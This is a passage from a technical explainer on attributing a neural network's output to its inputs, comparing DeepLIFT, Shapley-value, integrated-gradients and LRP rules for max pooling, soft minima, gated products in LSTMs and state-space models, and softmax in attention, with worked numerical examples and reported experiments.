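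φ₍ₖ₎ = Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (x₍ⱼ₎ − x₍ⱼ₋₁₎) / (n − j + 1)

In game theory, this is the solution to the *airport game*, in which airlines share the cost of a runway. Every plane needs the first stretch, only the larger planes need the next one, and only the largest needs the end. The airlines split the cost of each stretch equally among the planes that use it. Credit for a maximum is split the same way, because any input that reaches a given level can raise the output to that level. The first such input to switch gets the credit for that level, and each is equally likely to be first.

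For a max unit with inputs of 2, 3 and 6, the first 2 of the output is divided equally among all three inputs, so each gets 0.67. The next 1 is divided equally between the two larger inputs, which get 0.5 each, and the remaining 3 goes to the largest. The Shapley values are therefore 0.67, 1.17 and 4.17.

Chaining two-input maximums doesn't reproduce these values, even though the symmetric rule is exact at each step:

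| How the program computes the maximum | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(max(2, 3), 6), symmetric rule | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| max(2, max(3, 6)), symmetric rule | 1 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| One reduction, cross-maximum rule | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.67 | 1.17 | 4.17 |

The inner maximum becomes a single player in the outer one, so the order of nesting affects the result.

Sharing level by level also explains the scores in case (ii), where the reference isn't zero. Only b reaches the levels between 2 and 4 in the reference, and only a reaches them in the actual run. If a switches first, the maximum doesn't change at these levels. If b switches first, the maximum drops by 2 and a then restores it. Averaging the two orders gives a +1 and b −1. Above 4 only a matters, and it gets another 2. The totals are 3 for a and −1 for b.

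*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, describes a fast algorithm for the maximum. It sorts the inputs and computes the probability that each one will raise the maximum of those already switched. For M inputs, the number of steps grows as M² instead of M·2ᴹ, so a pooling window of nine pixels takes roughly 81 steps instead of 4,608. With a zero reference, the airport formula needs only a sort and a running total.

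Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP method passes DeepLIFT's multipliers backward but derives each unit's multipliers from exact Shapley values. They cite max pooling as one case where this improves on DeepLIFT. Captum's version instead averages ordinary DeepLIFT scores over many references and uses the cross-maximum rule for pooling, so inputs other than the window's maximum get no share of a rise in its output.

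In one study, 52 people recruited online divided credit for a maximum. They read about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and whose group earned $1 for each correct answer by the top scorer, or $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, whereas a winner-takes-all rule gives the first man all $5. The most common answer agreed with the Shapley values much better than with DeepLIFT or LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction.

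This is modest evidence for using Shapley values in a pooling layer. The story was about paying people, and participants may have felt that the second man deserved something for his effort, a reason that doesn't apply to pixels. In a window with responses of 5, 4, 4 and 4, the Shapley values are 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the pixel that set the output gets only 40% of the credit. That split is reasonable for showing which pixels could have supported the output, but it blurs an image meant to show which pixel set it.

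### Jumps when the winner changes

LRP research still uses winner-takes-all for max pooling. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove that, under every LRP rule they study, relevance can jump where the winner of a max unit changes. For max(x₁, x₂) with both inputs close to 1, the relevance is about (1, 0) on one side of the tie and (0, 1) on the other. At the tie, their theory allows any mixture of the two.

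The jump vanishes if the unit carries no relevance, or if its two leading inputs pass relevance back to the network's inputs in exactly the same way. The first case is common in practice. If every ReLU feeding a pooling window is off, all the values tie at zero, but the unit has no relevance to pass back.

ReLUs cause less trouble than max units. Gibaru and Nyiri show that z⁺, an LRP variant that counts only positive contributions to a unit, stays continuous when a single ReLU switches on or off. Choosing a different variant doesn't help at a max unit, because all of their rules treat it the same way.

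They also added noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to the input of VGG-16, an image classifier with max pooling, and measured how much the attributions changed. The attributions changed by 1.5% under the rule equivalent to gradient × input, which is also discontinuous at ReLUs, and by 0.06% to 0.11% under the others. Since all the rules treat pooling the same way, changes in which input is the maximum don't seem to cause much instability at this noise level. Larger changes to an image could change the maximum input in many more pooling windows.

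*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes attribution as a game in which two players choose routes from the output back to the inputs. A temperature setting controls how much the routes through a weighted sum concentrate on the strongest input. But at max pooling, the players always move to the input with the largest payoff, so the rule there is again winner-takes-all.

### Soft rules for min pooling

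A gradual division of credit would remove the jump. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, derive one for models that detect outliers. Their model, a one-class support vector machine, stores a set of typical examples of normal data. A new data point is an outlier only if it is far from all of these examples, so Kauffmann et al. rewrite the outlier score as a minimum over its distances to them.

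The minimum is soft, so every distance has some influence on it. Its form depends on how the model measures similarity. Here hⱼ is the distance to example j, adjusted for the example's weight in the model, and m is the number of examples.

| Type of similarity | Outlier score o | Relevance of example j |
|---|---|---|
| Falls off exponentially with distance | −log Σₖ exp(−hₖ) | o · exp(−hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−hₖ) |
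| Falls off more slowly (t-Student) | m / Σₖ (1/hₖ) | o · (1/hⱼ) / Σₖ (1/hₖ) |

For distances of 3 and 5, the exponential version gives a score of 2.87, with 2.53 going to the nearer example and 0.34 to the farther one. The second version, the harmonic mean, gives 3.75, split into 2.34 and 1.41. In both, the nearest example gets the most credit, but a small change in distance can't move all the credit at once.

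LRP has no explicit reference, but these rules have an implicit one. Kauffmann and his co-authors derive them by expanding the score around a point where it is zero, and this point is the reference. In the exponential version, they find it by subtracting o from every distance. The gaps between the distances stay the same along the path from the reference to the input, so the slopes do too, and multiplying each slope by o gives relevances that add up to exactly o. In the harmonic version, the reference is a distance of zero to every example, and the slopes are again constant along the path. Both rules are therefore integrated gradients for the soft minimum, with an unusual reference. No real data point could match the harmonic version's reference, since nothing can be at zero distance from several different examples.

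A further step passes each example's relevance to the input features, in proportion to the squared difference between the data point and that example in each feature. A pixel scores highly if its value differs strongly from its value in the nearest typical images.

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, extend the approach to k-means, which groups data points by assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre. The evidence that a point belongs to a cluster depends on its closest competitor, so they rewrite it as a soft minimum over the competing clusters. If the unit's inputs are aⱼ and its relevance is R, input j gets

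Rⱼ = R · exp(−β·aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−β·aₖ)

They call this *min-take-most*. Removing the minus signs gives *max-take-most*, the corresponding rule for a soft maximum. The number β, called the stiffness, controls how sharply the rule favours the winner:

| β | Share of the input at 3 | Share of the input at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

For a minimum, a small β gives a split close to the equal shares of the Shapley value, and a large β gives one close to the winner-takes-all split of integrated gradients. The clustering paper uses the model's β rather than choosing one for fairness. The model's β is set so that the most likely cluster's probability averages about 0.9, or 0.8 for standard k-means.

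In a test on handwritten digits, Kauffmann and his co-authors replaced pixels in order of relevance and measured how fast the evidence for a cluster fell. Their method beat the squared gradient and gradient × input but lost to integrated gradients and a simple linear approximation. Those two had an advantage because they used the same reference point that supplied the replacement pixels. Finding that point takes a lot of computation. The test covers the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the pooling rule contributed.

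Later work applies the soft rules to other models. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses min-take-most to compute how much each training image contributes to a new image's anomaly score. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) treats a support vector machine as a soft maximum followed by a soft minimum, and multiplies the shares from the two steps. It also covers k-nearest-neighbor classifiers, whose outcome depends on the example ranked (k + 1)/2 by distance in each class. The rule spreads the relevance evenly over that example and those ranked just before and after it.

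None of these soft rules can directly replace a DeepLIFT rule, because they use only the actual input values and ignore the reference values. In case (i), where a stays at 3 and b falls from 5 to 1, max-take-most with β = 1 gives a 88% of the relevance. This is sensible for explaining the output's value of 3, which comes from a, but not for explaining why the output fell from 5, since a didn't change.

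## Rules for products and gates

Unlike a max unit, which outputs one of its inputs, a product depends on all of its factors. Many networks multiply two values that both depend on the input. Usually one of them is a *gate*, which controls how much of the other, the *signal*, gets through. If the gate were constant, it would be an ordinary weight and the Linear rule would cover it. But both factors can differ from their reference values, so a rule has to divide the change in the product between them.

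The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory c:

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·zₜ

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate i sets how much of the new signal z enters. A third gate scales what the cell passes on. Each gate is the sigmoid of a weighted sum, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Language models often use a gated design called SwiGLU, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that have adopted it. A SwiGLU unit computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, z and v, and outputs SiLU(z)·v. State-space models, another kind of sequence model, update their memory with products of two and three factors. (Attention also multiplies values that depend on the input, and the next section covers it.)

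### The symmetric rule

Let y = a·b. Writing each factor as its reference value plus its difference and multiplying out gives

Δy = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb

The first term is the change that a would cause alone, and the second is the change that b would cause alone. The third, the interaction, appears only if both factors change. In their 2016 account of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues give each factor half of the interaction, which leads to these multipliers:

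m(a→y) = b⁰ + ½Δb = ½(b⁰ + b)

m(b→y) = a⁰ + ½Δa = ½(a⁰ + a)

Each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's reference and actual values.

Suppose a gate opens from 0.1 to 0.9 while its signal rises from 0 to 10, so that the product rises from 0 to 9. The signal averages 5, so the gate contributes 5 × 0.8 = 4. The gate averages 0.5, so the signal contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Shrikumar and colleagues present these multipliers only as "viable choices", but they match both standards from earlier sections, the Shapley value and integrated gradients. If the signal changes first, it adds 0.1 × 10 = 1, and if it changes second, it adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. The Shapley value is the average of these, 5, which is also what the rule gives. Integrated gradients gives 5 too, because each factor changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so its average is the midpoint. Although the two standards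 give different results for min(3, 5), they give the same result for any product in which each factor appears once.

The rule also never divides by a difference. It needs no fallback when a factor stays the same, and its scores don't jump.

The Rescale rule then passes the gate's credit back through the sigmoid that produced the gate. Trained gates are often nearly shut or fully open, so the sigmoid is saturated. Shrikumar and colleagues mention LSTM gates as one reason to compare activations with a reference instead of using gradients.

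### The ordinary gradient counts the interaction twice

The slope of a·b with respect to a is b. A program that overrides the slopes of ReLUs and sigmoids but leaves products alone will therefore use b as the multiplier of a, and a as the multiplier of b. Ancona and colleagues point out that this breaks completeness, using the function

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

They give no numbers, but the problem appears with a reference of (0, 0) and an actual input of (3, 2). Both ReLUs' outputs go from 0 to 2, so h rises from 0 to 4. The first ReLU's total input goes from −1 to 2, so its secant slope is 2/3. The second's secant slope is 1.

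| Rule at the product | x₁ | x₂ | Total (should be 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 2 × 2/3 × 3 = 4 | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 | 8 |
| Symmetric rule | 1 × 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients of h | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |

At any product, the gradient gives bΔa + aΔb, which exceeds the true change by ΔaΔb, so the threshold in the first ReLU does not cause the failure. In the example of the opening gate, the gradient assigns 8 to the gate and 9 to the signal, a total of 17, although the product rises by only 9.

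Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT gave no meaningful results on LSTMs. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, reply that the experiment used plain backpropagation at the products, which breaks the conservation of credit, and so was inconclusive for recurrent networks. The failure is evidence against DeepLIFT without a product rule, but it provides little evidence about DeepLIFT with one.

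### Four LRP rules for a gate

Researchers working on layer-wise relevance propagation studied gates more actively. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) compares four ways of dividing a product's value between the gate and the signal. The last two columns below apply when the product's relevance equals its value.

| Rule | Share of the gate g | g = 0.9, s = 10: gate, signal | g = 0.9, s = −1: gate, signal |
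|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 0, 9 | 0, −0.9 |
| Half each | ½ | 4.5, 4.5 | −0.45, −0.45 |
| Proportional | g / (g + s) | 0.74, 8.26 | 8.1, −9 |
| Proportional to absolute values | as above, ignoring signs | 0.74, 8.26 | −0.43, −0.47 |

The proportional rule copies the LRP rule for sums, which works poorly for products. When the gate and the signal have opposite signs, their sum can be close to zero, and the two scores become much larger than the product they explain. An LSTM's signal usually comes from a tanh, so values near −1 are normal. To keep the rule stable, Arras and colleagues had to add a term of 0.2 to the denominator, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

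Using absolute values removes the blow-up, but the gate's share then depends on the signal's units. If a network stored its signal in units ten times smaller and divided by ten afterwards, its output would be the same, but the gate's share would fall from 8% to 1%. The half rule and signal-take-all don't depend on units.

### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) presents contextual decomposition, a method that divides an LSTM's products among words instead of factors. For a given phrase in the input, it splits every value in the network into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves anything else.

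1. Each gate and each signal is a sigmoid or tanh of a sum. The method divides its value among the terms of that sum by averaging over the orders in which they could be added, as the Shapley value does. There are at most four terms, so this is quick.
2. The product of the gate and the signal then becomes a product of two sums, which the method multiplies out.
3. Terms that come only from the phrase go to the phrase. All the others, including every interaction between the phrase and its context, go to the remainder.

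Suppose the phrase contributes 0.3 to an input gate and 0.5 to the signal, and the context contributes 0.2 to the gate and 0.4 to the signal. The product of gate and signal is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The phrase gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the remainder gets 0.30. Of that 0.30, 0.08 comes from the context alone and 0.22 from the interaction between phrase and context. The symmetric rule would split the interaction equally, giving the phrase 0.26 and the context 0.19.

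Leaving interactions out of a phrase's score helps show what the phrase would mean by itself. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scores "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the four methods Murdoch and colleagues compared it with score "favorite" as neutral or negative. But the scores of separate phrases no longer add up to the output, because none includes the interactions. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies this division of credit between a phrase and its interactions as a source of approximation error.

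Gates aren't treated uniformly either. Murdoch and colleagues decompose the input and forget gates but treat the output gate as a fixed weight, because decomposing it didn't improve their results.

### The LSTM tests of 2019

Arras and colleagues tested all these rules on a task where the relevant inputs are known. Each step of a sequence holds one number, in either an ordinary slot or a special one. Exactly two steps, at random positions, use the special slot, and the network has to add those two numbers or subtract the second from the first. In a correct explanation, the score for each of these two steps should rise and fall with its number (with the opposite sign if the number is subtracted), and all other steps should score zero.

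An LSTM with a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters can learn this. For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 such networks on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and computed explanations for 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The table shows the average correlation between each number and its score, and the share of total absolute credit assigned to the two relevant steps.

| Method | Addition: correlations | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share |
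|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1, 1 | 100% | 1, −1 | 100% |
| Signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% |
| Half each | 0.29, 0.51 | 54% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42% |
| Proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 18% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% |
| Absolute values | 0.07, 0.12 | 18% | 0.01, −0.23 | 15% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | −0.26, −0.50 | 49% |
| Gradient × input | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% |
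| One-at-a-time removal | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% |

Subtraction is harder because the network has to store the order of the numbers, which it does with its gates. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails on subtraction because it divides each sigmoid inaccurately when the gates are saturated. Saturation may also explain why gradient × input does so well. The slope of a saturated gate is almost zero, so gradient × input gives the gate almost no credit, much like signal-take-all.

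They also tested the rules on an LSTM that rates the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. They took 1,849 sentences of at least ten words and deleted up to three words from each, starting with the highest-scoring words. They measured how much accuracy fell on sentences the network had originally classified correctly. They scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and choosing words by their individual effect on the predicted probability scores 100. Signal-take-all scored 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient × input 66, the proportional rule 15, the absolute-value rule −1 and the half-each rule −3.

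These results made signal-take-all the preferred rule for LSTMs, but the arithmetic task's scoring partly presupposes that this rule is right. It counts any credit to the other steps as an error, although the numbers at those steps may be what keeps the gate shut. Neither test included the symmetric rule with a real reference. The half rule differs from it by ignoring the gate's value in the reference run, which is above zero in an LSTM and often substantial.

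### Should a gate get any credit?

Arras and colleagues defend signal-take-all by arguing that LSTM gates are meant to control the flow of information and aren't information themselves. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) likewise treats gates as weights that differ from one time step to the next. Arras and colleagues report that, in that paper, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule performed as well as LRP when it treated gates as weights.

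Expanding the product around a nearby point where it is zero also supports giving the signal all the credit. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so σ(z_g)·tanh(z_s) is zero only where the signal is zero. The nearest such point has the same gate value and differs only in the signal, so the gate gets no credit. The signal's term equals the whole product if the signal uses ReLU or no nonlinearity, and approximates it if the signal uses tanh.

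This argument depends on choosing a reference in which the gate is already open. DeepLIFT gets its reference by running the network on a reference input, where the gate may be shut. Freezing the gate at its actual value then attributes gΔs to the signal and omits s⁰Δg. If the signal rises from 5 to 10 while the gate opens from 0.1 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.5 to 9, an increase of 8.5. Signal-take-all accounts for only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The missing 4 is s⁰Δg = 5 × 0.8, the effect of opening the gate on the reference signal.

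Arras and colleagues give the clearest example of a failure of their own signal-take-all rule. In a simple game, an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only if it has already picked up a moneybag. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves, then traced the prediction back with different rules. Signal-take-all credited the coins but not the moneybag. The network had stored the moneybag in memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter, so the moneybag influenced the prediction only through the gate. The half rule and the proportional rule both credited the moneybag.

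They also report that signal-take-all did worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells, which suggests that the larger network was using its gates to store the numbers. Training doesn't ensure that a gate acts only as a switch, even if its designer intended it to.

The best share for a gate may also depend on what the scores are used for. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) divides a language model's computation into content and control pathways and splits credit between them with adjustable weights. The control pathways include SwiGLU's gates and the parts of attention that determine which tokens it draws on. On a set of factual sentences, the method ranked input words best when content got 50% to 70% of the credit, but ranked the model's internal components best when content got about 20%. Jantsch and colleagues settled on equal weights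 as the most stable compromise. The weights also applied to attention, so these results don't measure the effect of gates alone.

### Halving is the symmetric rule with a zero reference

If both reference values are zero, the symmetric rule reduces to the half rule from LRP. The multipliers become ½b and ½a, each half the ordinary gradient, so each factor contributes ½ab.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) halves the gradient at the product in each SwiGLU unit, so that gradient × input adds up to the unit's output. The paper treats the sigmoid inside SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) as a constant, which makes the unit a constant times the product of two weighted sums of the same inputs. Doubling all the inputs then quadruples the output, and for any function that scales this way, gradient × input adds up to exactly twice the output. Without the correction,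 credit would double at every gated layer, and the credit for a path through three of them would be eight times too large.

Treating σ(z) as a constant is equivalent to applying DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to SiLU with a reference of zero. SiLU(0) is 0, so the secant slope from zero is SiLU(z)/z, which is σ(z). This treatment of the gated layer therefore applies the Rescale rule and then the symmetric rule, with zero as the reference for both.

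The half rule is part of relevance patching, a method from *RelP* (2025) that estimates what would happen if a component of a language model took its value from a different prompt. Across several GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, its estimates were generally closer to the true effects than estimates from the plain gradient. Relevance patching also changes how credit passes through other layers, so the improvement can't be attributed to halving alone.

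The second prompt acts as a reference, and at a gated product its values are rarely zero. Halving is then no longer complete. In the example where the gate opens from 0.1 to 0.9 and the signal rises from 0 to 10:

| Multipliers | Gate | Signal | Total (should be 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gradient at the actual input | 4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Half the gradient at the reference | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Symmetric rule | 4 | 5 | 9 |

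The third row is the sum of the first two. Arora and colleagues take the gradient at the actual input in their paired tests, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes it at the altered prompt. Both aim to find influential components, which doesn't require the scores to add up. But a program that already runs both prompts has the values needed for the symmetric rule.

### Three factors

VMamba, a state-space model for images, reads an image as a sequence of patches and updates its memory h at each step:

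hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + τₜBₜuₜ

Here u is the new content, B controls how it enters the memory, and τ is a step size that also affects Ā, the fraction of the old memory that stays. The model computes τ and B from the input, so all three factors of the last term can change. MambaLRP, an LRP method for this family of models, treats τ and B as constants, which amounts to signal-take-all. In MambaLIFT, Kakati and Puhan instead extend the symmetric rule.

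For y = abc, the change in y has seven terms: three in which one factor changes, three in which two change together, and one in which all three do. Each factor gets all of its own term, half of each pair and a third of the triple:

C(a→y) = b⁰c⁰Δa + ½c⁰ΔaΔb + ½b⁰ΔaΔc + ⅓ΔaΔbΔc

Swapping letters gives the formulas for b and c. If one factor stays the same, the rule reduces to the two-factor rule for the others. Kakati and Puhan prove that the rule gives the Shapley values of this one product, not of the whole network.

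A programmer could instead apply the two-factor rule twice, first to a pair of factors and then to the pair's product and the remaining factor. The attributions depend on which pair comes first, just as nesting affected the maximum of three numbers, but their average over the three pairings equals the direct rule's result. A programmer could also change the factors in a fixed order, which gives each interaction to whichever of its factors changes last.

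The table applies these options to a small example in which τ goes from 1 to 2, B from 1 to 3 and u from 0 to 4, so the product rises from 0 to 24. The last column comes from an ablation by Kakati and Puhan, who changed only this rule in VMamba and compared the resulting image maps with those of the direct rule over 1,000 images.

| Rule | Example: τ, B, u | Total (should be 24) | Rank correlation with the direct rule in VMamba |
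|---|---|---|---|
| Direct three-factor rule | 4.67, 6.67, 12.67 | 24 | 1 |
| Pair τ and B first | 4, 6, 14 | 24 | 0.996 |
| Pair B and u first | 6, 6, 12 | 24 | 0.997 |
| Pair τ and u first | 4, 8, 12 | 24 | 0.995 |
| Fixed order τ, B, u | 0, 0, 24 | 24 | 0.825 |
| Fixed order u, B, τ | 12, 8, 4 | 24 | 0.849 |
| First-order terms only | 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0.151 |

The choice of pairing hardly matters in practice. The resulting maps differ from the direct rule's by about 5% to 6% in overall size, while the fixed orders' maps differ by 37% to 43%, even though all of these rules are complete.

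Dropping the interactions is much worse. With only first-order terms, the scores for the whole network added up to −0.7% of the change in output. The error presumably builds up as credit passes through 14 blocks, each with its own products.

The correlations measure agreement with the direct rule, not accuracy, because nobody knows the correct map for a real image. They do show that treating the factors symmetrically affects the map far more than the choice of symmetric rule does.

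### Carrying credit through memory

The other term in VMamba's update, Āₜhₜ₋₁, is a two-factor product that repeats at every step. Under the symmetric rule, the multiplier from one memory state to the next is the average of Ā's reference and actual values, and the multiplier over many steps is the product of these averages.

Small differences between rules therefore compound. Suppose Ā is 0.5 in the reference run and 0.9 in the actual run at every step. After ten steps, the symmetric rule carries back 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the multiplier. Using only the actual values carries back 35%, and using only the reference values carries back 0.1%. All three rules can be complete, because each assigns to the changes in Ā whatever it doesn't assign to the old memory.

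In Kakati and Puhan's tests, maps that used the actual values had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the symmetric rule's maps, compared with 0.54 for maps that used the reference values.

LSTMs have the same structure, with the forget gate in place of Ā. Arras and colleagues show that signal-take-all multiplies credit by the gate's actual value at each step back, so only recent steps get much credit unless the gate stays close to 1. A forget gate of 0.9 leaves 0.5% of the credit after 50 steps. This may be correct, since the network has discarded most of the information from that long ago.

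Cutting the memory short to save computation does cause errors. Kakati and Puhan tried crediting each step only for its effect on outputs up to a fixed number of steps later:

| Steps included after the current one | Total, as a share of the change in output | Rank correlation with the full rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.86 |
| 16 | 72% | 0.93 |
| 64 | 101% | 0.98 |
| 256 | 101% | 0.998 |

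The total falls before it rises because some of the delayed effects are negative. A total close to 100% can therefore be partly luck. At 64 steps, the total is within about 1% of the true change, but the map still differs from the full rule's map by 8% in overall size.

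## Softmax, attention and normalisation layers

Attention also multiplies two quantities that depend on the input, and one of them comes from a softmax, which needs its own rule. Transformers use attention to move information between tokens. Each token produces a query, a key and a value vector. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its size.

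In softmax and normalisation layers, every output depends on every input. If two logits go from (0, 0) to (2, 0), their softmax probabilities go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.881, 0.119). The second probability falls by 0.381 although its own logit stays at 0, so a one-input rule would have to divide −0.381 by 0 to get its multiplier.

Softmax is also a smooth version of picking the maximum. With logits of (20, 0), the first probability is above 0.99999999. The inputs therefore still compete, which is what made max units hard to explain, but the output changes without sudden jumps.

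### A finite rule for softmax

For DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues derive a softmax rule by working with logarithms. The logarithm of a softmax probability is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − a, where a = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

so the other logits affect pᵢ only through the single number a. The rule follows in three steps.

1. Let ℓᵢ = Δpᵢ / Δ(log pᵢ). This is the *logarithmic mean* of the reference and actual probabilities, which always lies between them. (If the two are equal, ℓᵢ is their common value.) Then Δpᵢ = ℓᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δa).
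2. The probabilities sum to 1 in both runs, so their changes sum to 0. This gives Δa = Σⱼ ℓⱼΔzⱼ / τ, where τ = Σⱼ ℓⱼ. In other words, Δa is a weighted average of the changes in the logits.
3. Substituting this into the first equation gives the multipliers. The multiplier from zᵢ to pᵢ is ℓᵢ − ℓᵢ²/τ, and the multiplier from any other logit zⱼ to pᵢ is −ℓᵢℓⱼ/τ.

For the change from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the numbers are:

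| Logit | Reference p | Actual p | Change in log p | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.566 | 0.673 |
| z₂ | 0.5 | 0.119 | −1.434 | 0.266 |

The two values of ℓ add up to τ = 0.938. The multiplier from z₁ to p₁ is 0.673 − 0.673²/0.938 = 0.190, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives 0.381, the full change in p₁. Multiplying the same difference by the gradient at the actual input, 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105, gives 0.21. Using the gradient at the reference, 0.25, gives 0.5.

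With two logits, p₁ is the sigmoid of z₁ − z₂, and the rule gives the same answer as Rescale applied to that sigmoid. With three or more, completeness no longer settles the split. Here are the scores for p₁ when the logits go from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 0):

| Method | z₁ | z₂ | Total (should be 0.332) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaTrace | 0.476 | −0.145 | 0.332 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | −0.149 | 0.332 |
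| Shapley value | 0.453 | −0.122 | 0.332 |
| Gradient at the actual input × difference | 0.445 | −0.163 | 0.283 |

The first three are close here, but they can be far apart when the logits rise together. If both go from 0 to 10, the probabilities stay at 0.5, and DeltaTrace gives z₁ and z₂ scores of 2.5 and −2.5 for p₁, while the Shapley values are 0.5 and −0.5. A probability can't change by more than 1, so neither DeltaTrace score can be the effect of changing z₁ or z₂. This is the weakness Rescale has when large terms cancel, and a query that raises its scores with every key could trigger it.

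DeltaTrace uses the same derivation at the end of the network to explain the log-probability of each response token. The multiplier from zⱼ to log pᵢ is −ℓⱼ/τ, plus 1 if j = i.

### Building softmax from smaller steps

When a program calls softmax as a function, Captum instead replaces it with four steps that already have rules: subtract the largest logit from all of them, take exponentials, add them up, and divide each exponential by the sum. The subtraction doesn't affect the probabilities, but it keeps the exponentials from becoming too large to store.

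*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues for this approach in LRP. New kinds of layer keep appearing, and each would otherwise need its own rule, but they all break down into a limited set of elementary operations. The approach works only if the rule for every operation is right, and Captum's rule for subtracting the largest logit is wrong. It treats each shifted logit as depending only on its original value, when it also depends on the largest logit.

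When the logits change from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the shifted logits change from (0, 0) to (0, −2). The first logit rose by 2 but its shifted value stayed the same, so its multiplier is 0. The second logit didn't change, so its contribution is 0. Both therefore score 0, although p₁ rose by 0.381.

A completeness check would catch that error, but it would miss a worse one. If the actual logits are (2, 0.01), the second shifted logit falls by 1.99 while the logit itself rises by 0.01, which gives a multiplier of −199. The rule then attributes the entire rise in p₁, about 0.38, to the second logit, although raising that logit can only lower p₁. The check passes because the total is correct. Treating the largest logit as a separate value with its own max rule would fix both errors, as would skipping the subtraction.

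If the program uses PyTorch's softmax layer instead of the function, Captum applies another rule, the ratio Δpᵢ/Δzᵢ computed separately for each position. This gives z₁ the correct 0.381 for the rise in p₁. But it gives no credit for the matching fall in p₂, because z₂ didn't change and the rule never passes credit from p₂ to z₁.

### Attention products

The rest of an attention layer consists of two products. Liang and colleagues apply the symmetric product rule to both. With P for the weights, V for the values, Q for the queries and K for the keys, and a bar for the average of the reference and actual values:

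Δ(PV) = P̄·ΔV + ΔP·V̄

Δ(QKᵀ) = ΔQ·K̄ᵀ + Q̄·ΔKᵀ

Captum's rule for multiplying matrices is the same.

In a small example, one token attends to two others, and every vector has a single entry. The query goes from 1 to 2. The first token's key goes from 0 to 1 and its value from 4 to 10. The second token's key stays at 0 and its value at 2. The scores then go from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the weights change as before, and the output rises from 3 to 9.05.

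1. The first token's weight averages 0.690, so its value contributes 0.690 × 6 = 4.14.
2. The two values average 7 and 2, so the change in weights contributes 0.381 × 7 − 0.381 × 2 = 1.90.
3. The softmax rule passes this 1.90 back to the first score, which rose by 2, so that score's multiplier is 0.952.
4. The score is the query times the key. The query gets 0.5 × 1 × 0.952 = 0.48, and the key gets 1.5 × 1 × 0.952 = 1.43.

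The contributions of 4.14, 0.48 and 1.43 add up to the rise of 6.05.

Some newer models replace part of their attention with a running memory, which saves computation on long texts. Each step of one such design, Gated DeltaNet, multiplies several changing quantities. Liang and colleagues divide the change in the product among its factors by changing them one at a time in a fixed order, then in the reverse order, and averaging the two results. This gives the Shapley value for two factors, but for three it covers only two of the six possible orders. In the previous section's example of τ, B and u, it would give 6, 4 and 14, whereas the Shapley values are 4.67, 6.67 and 12.67.

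### Normalisation

Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square:

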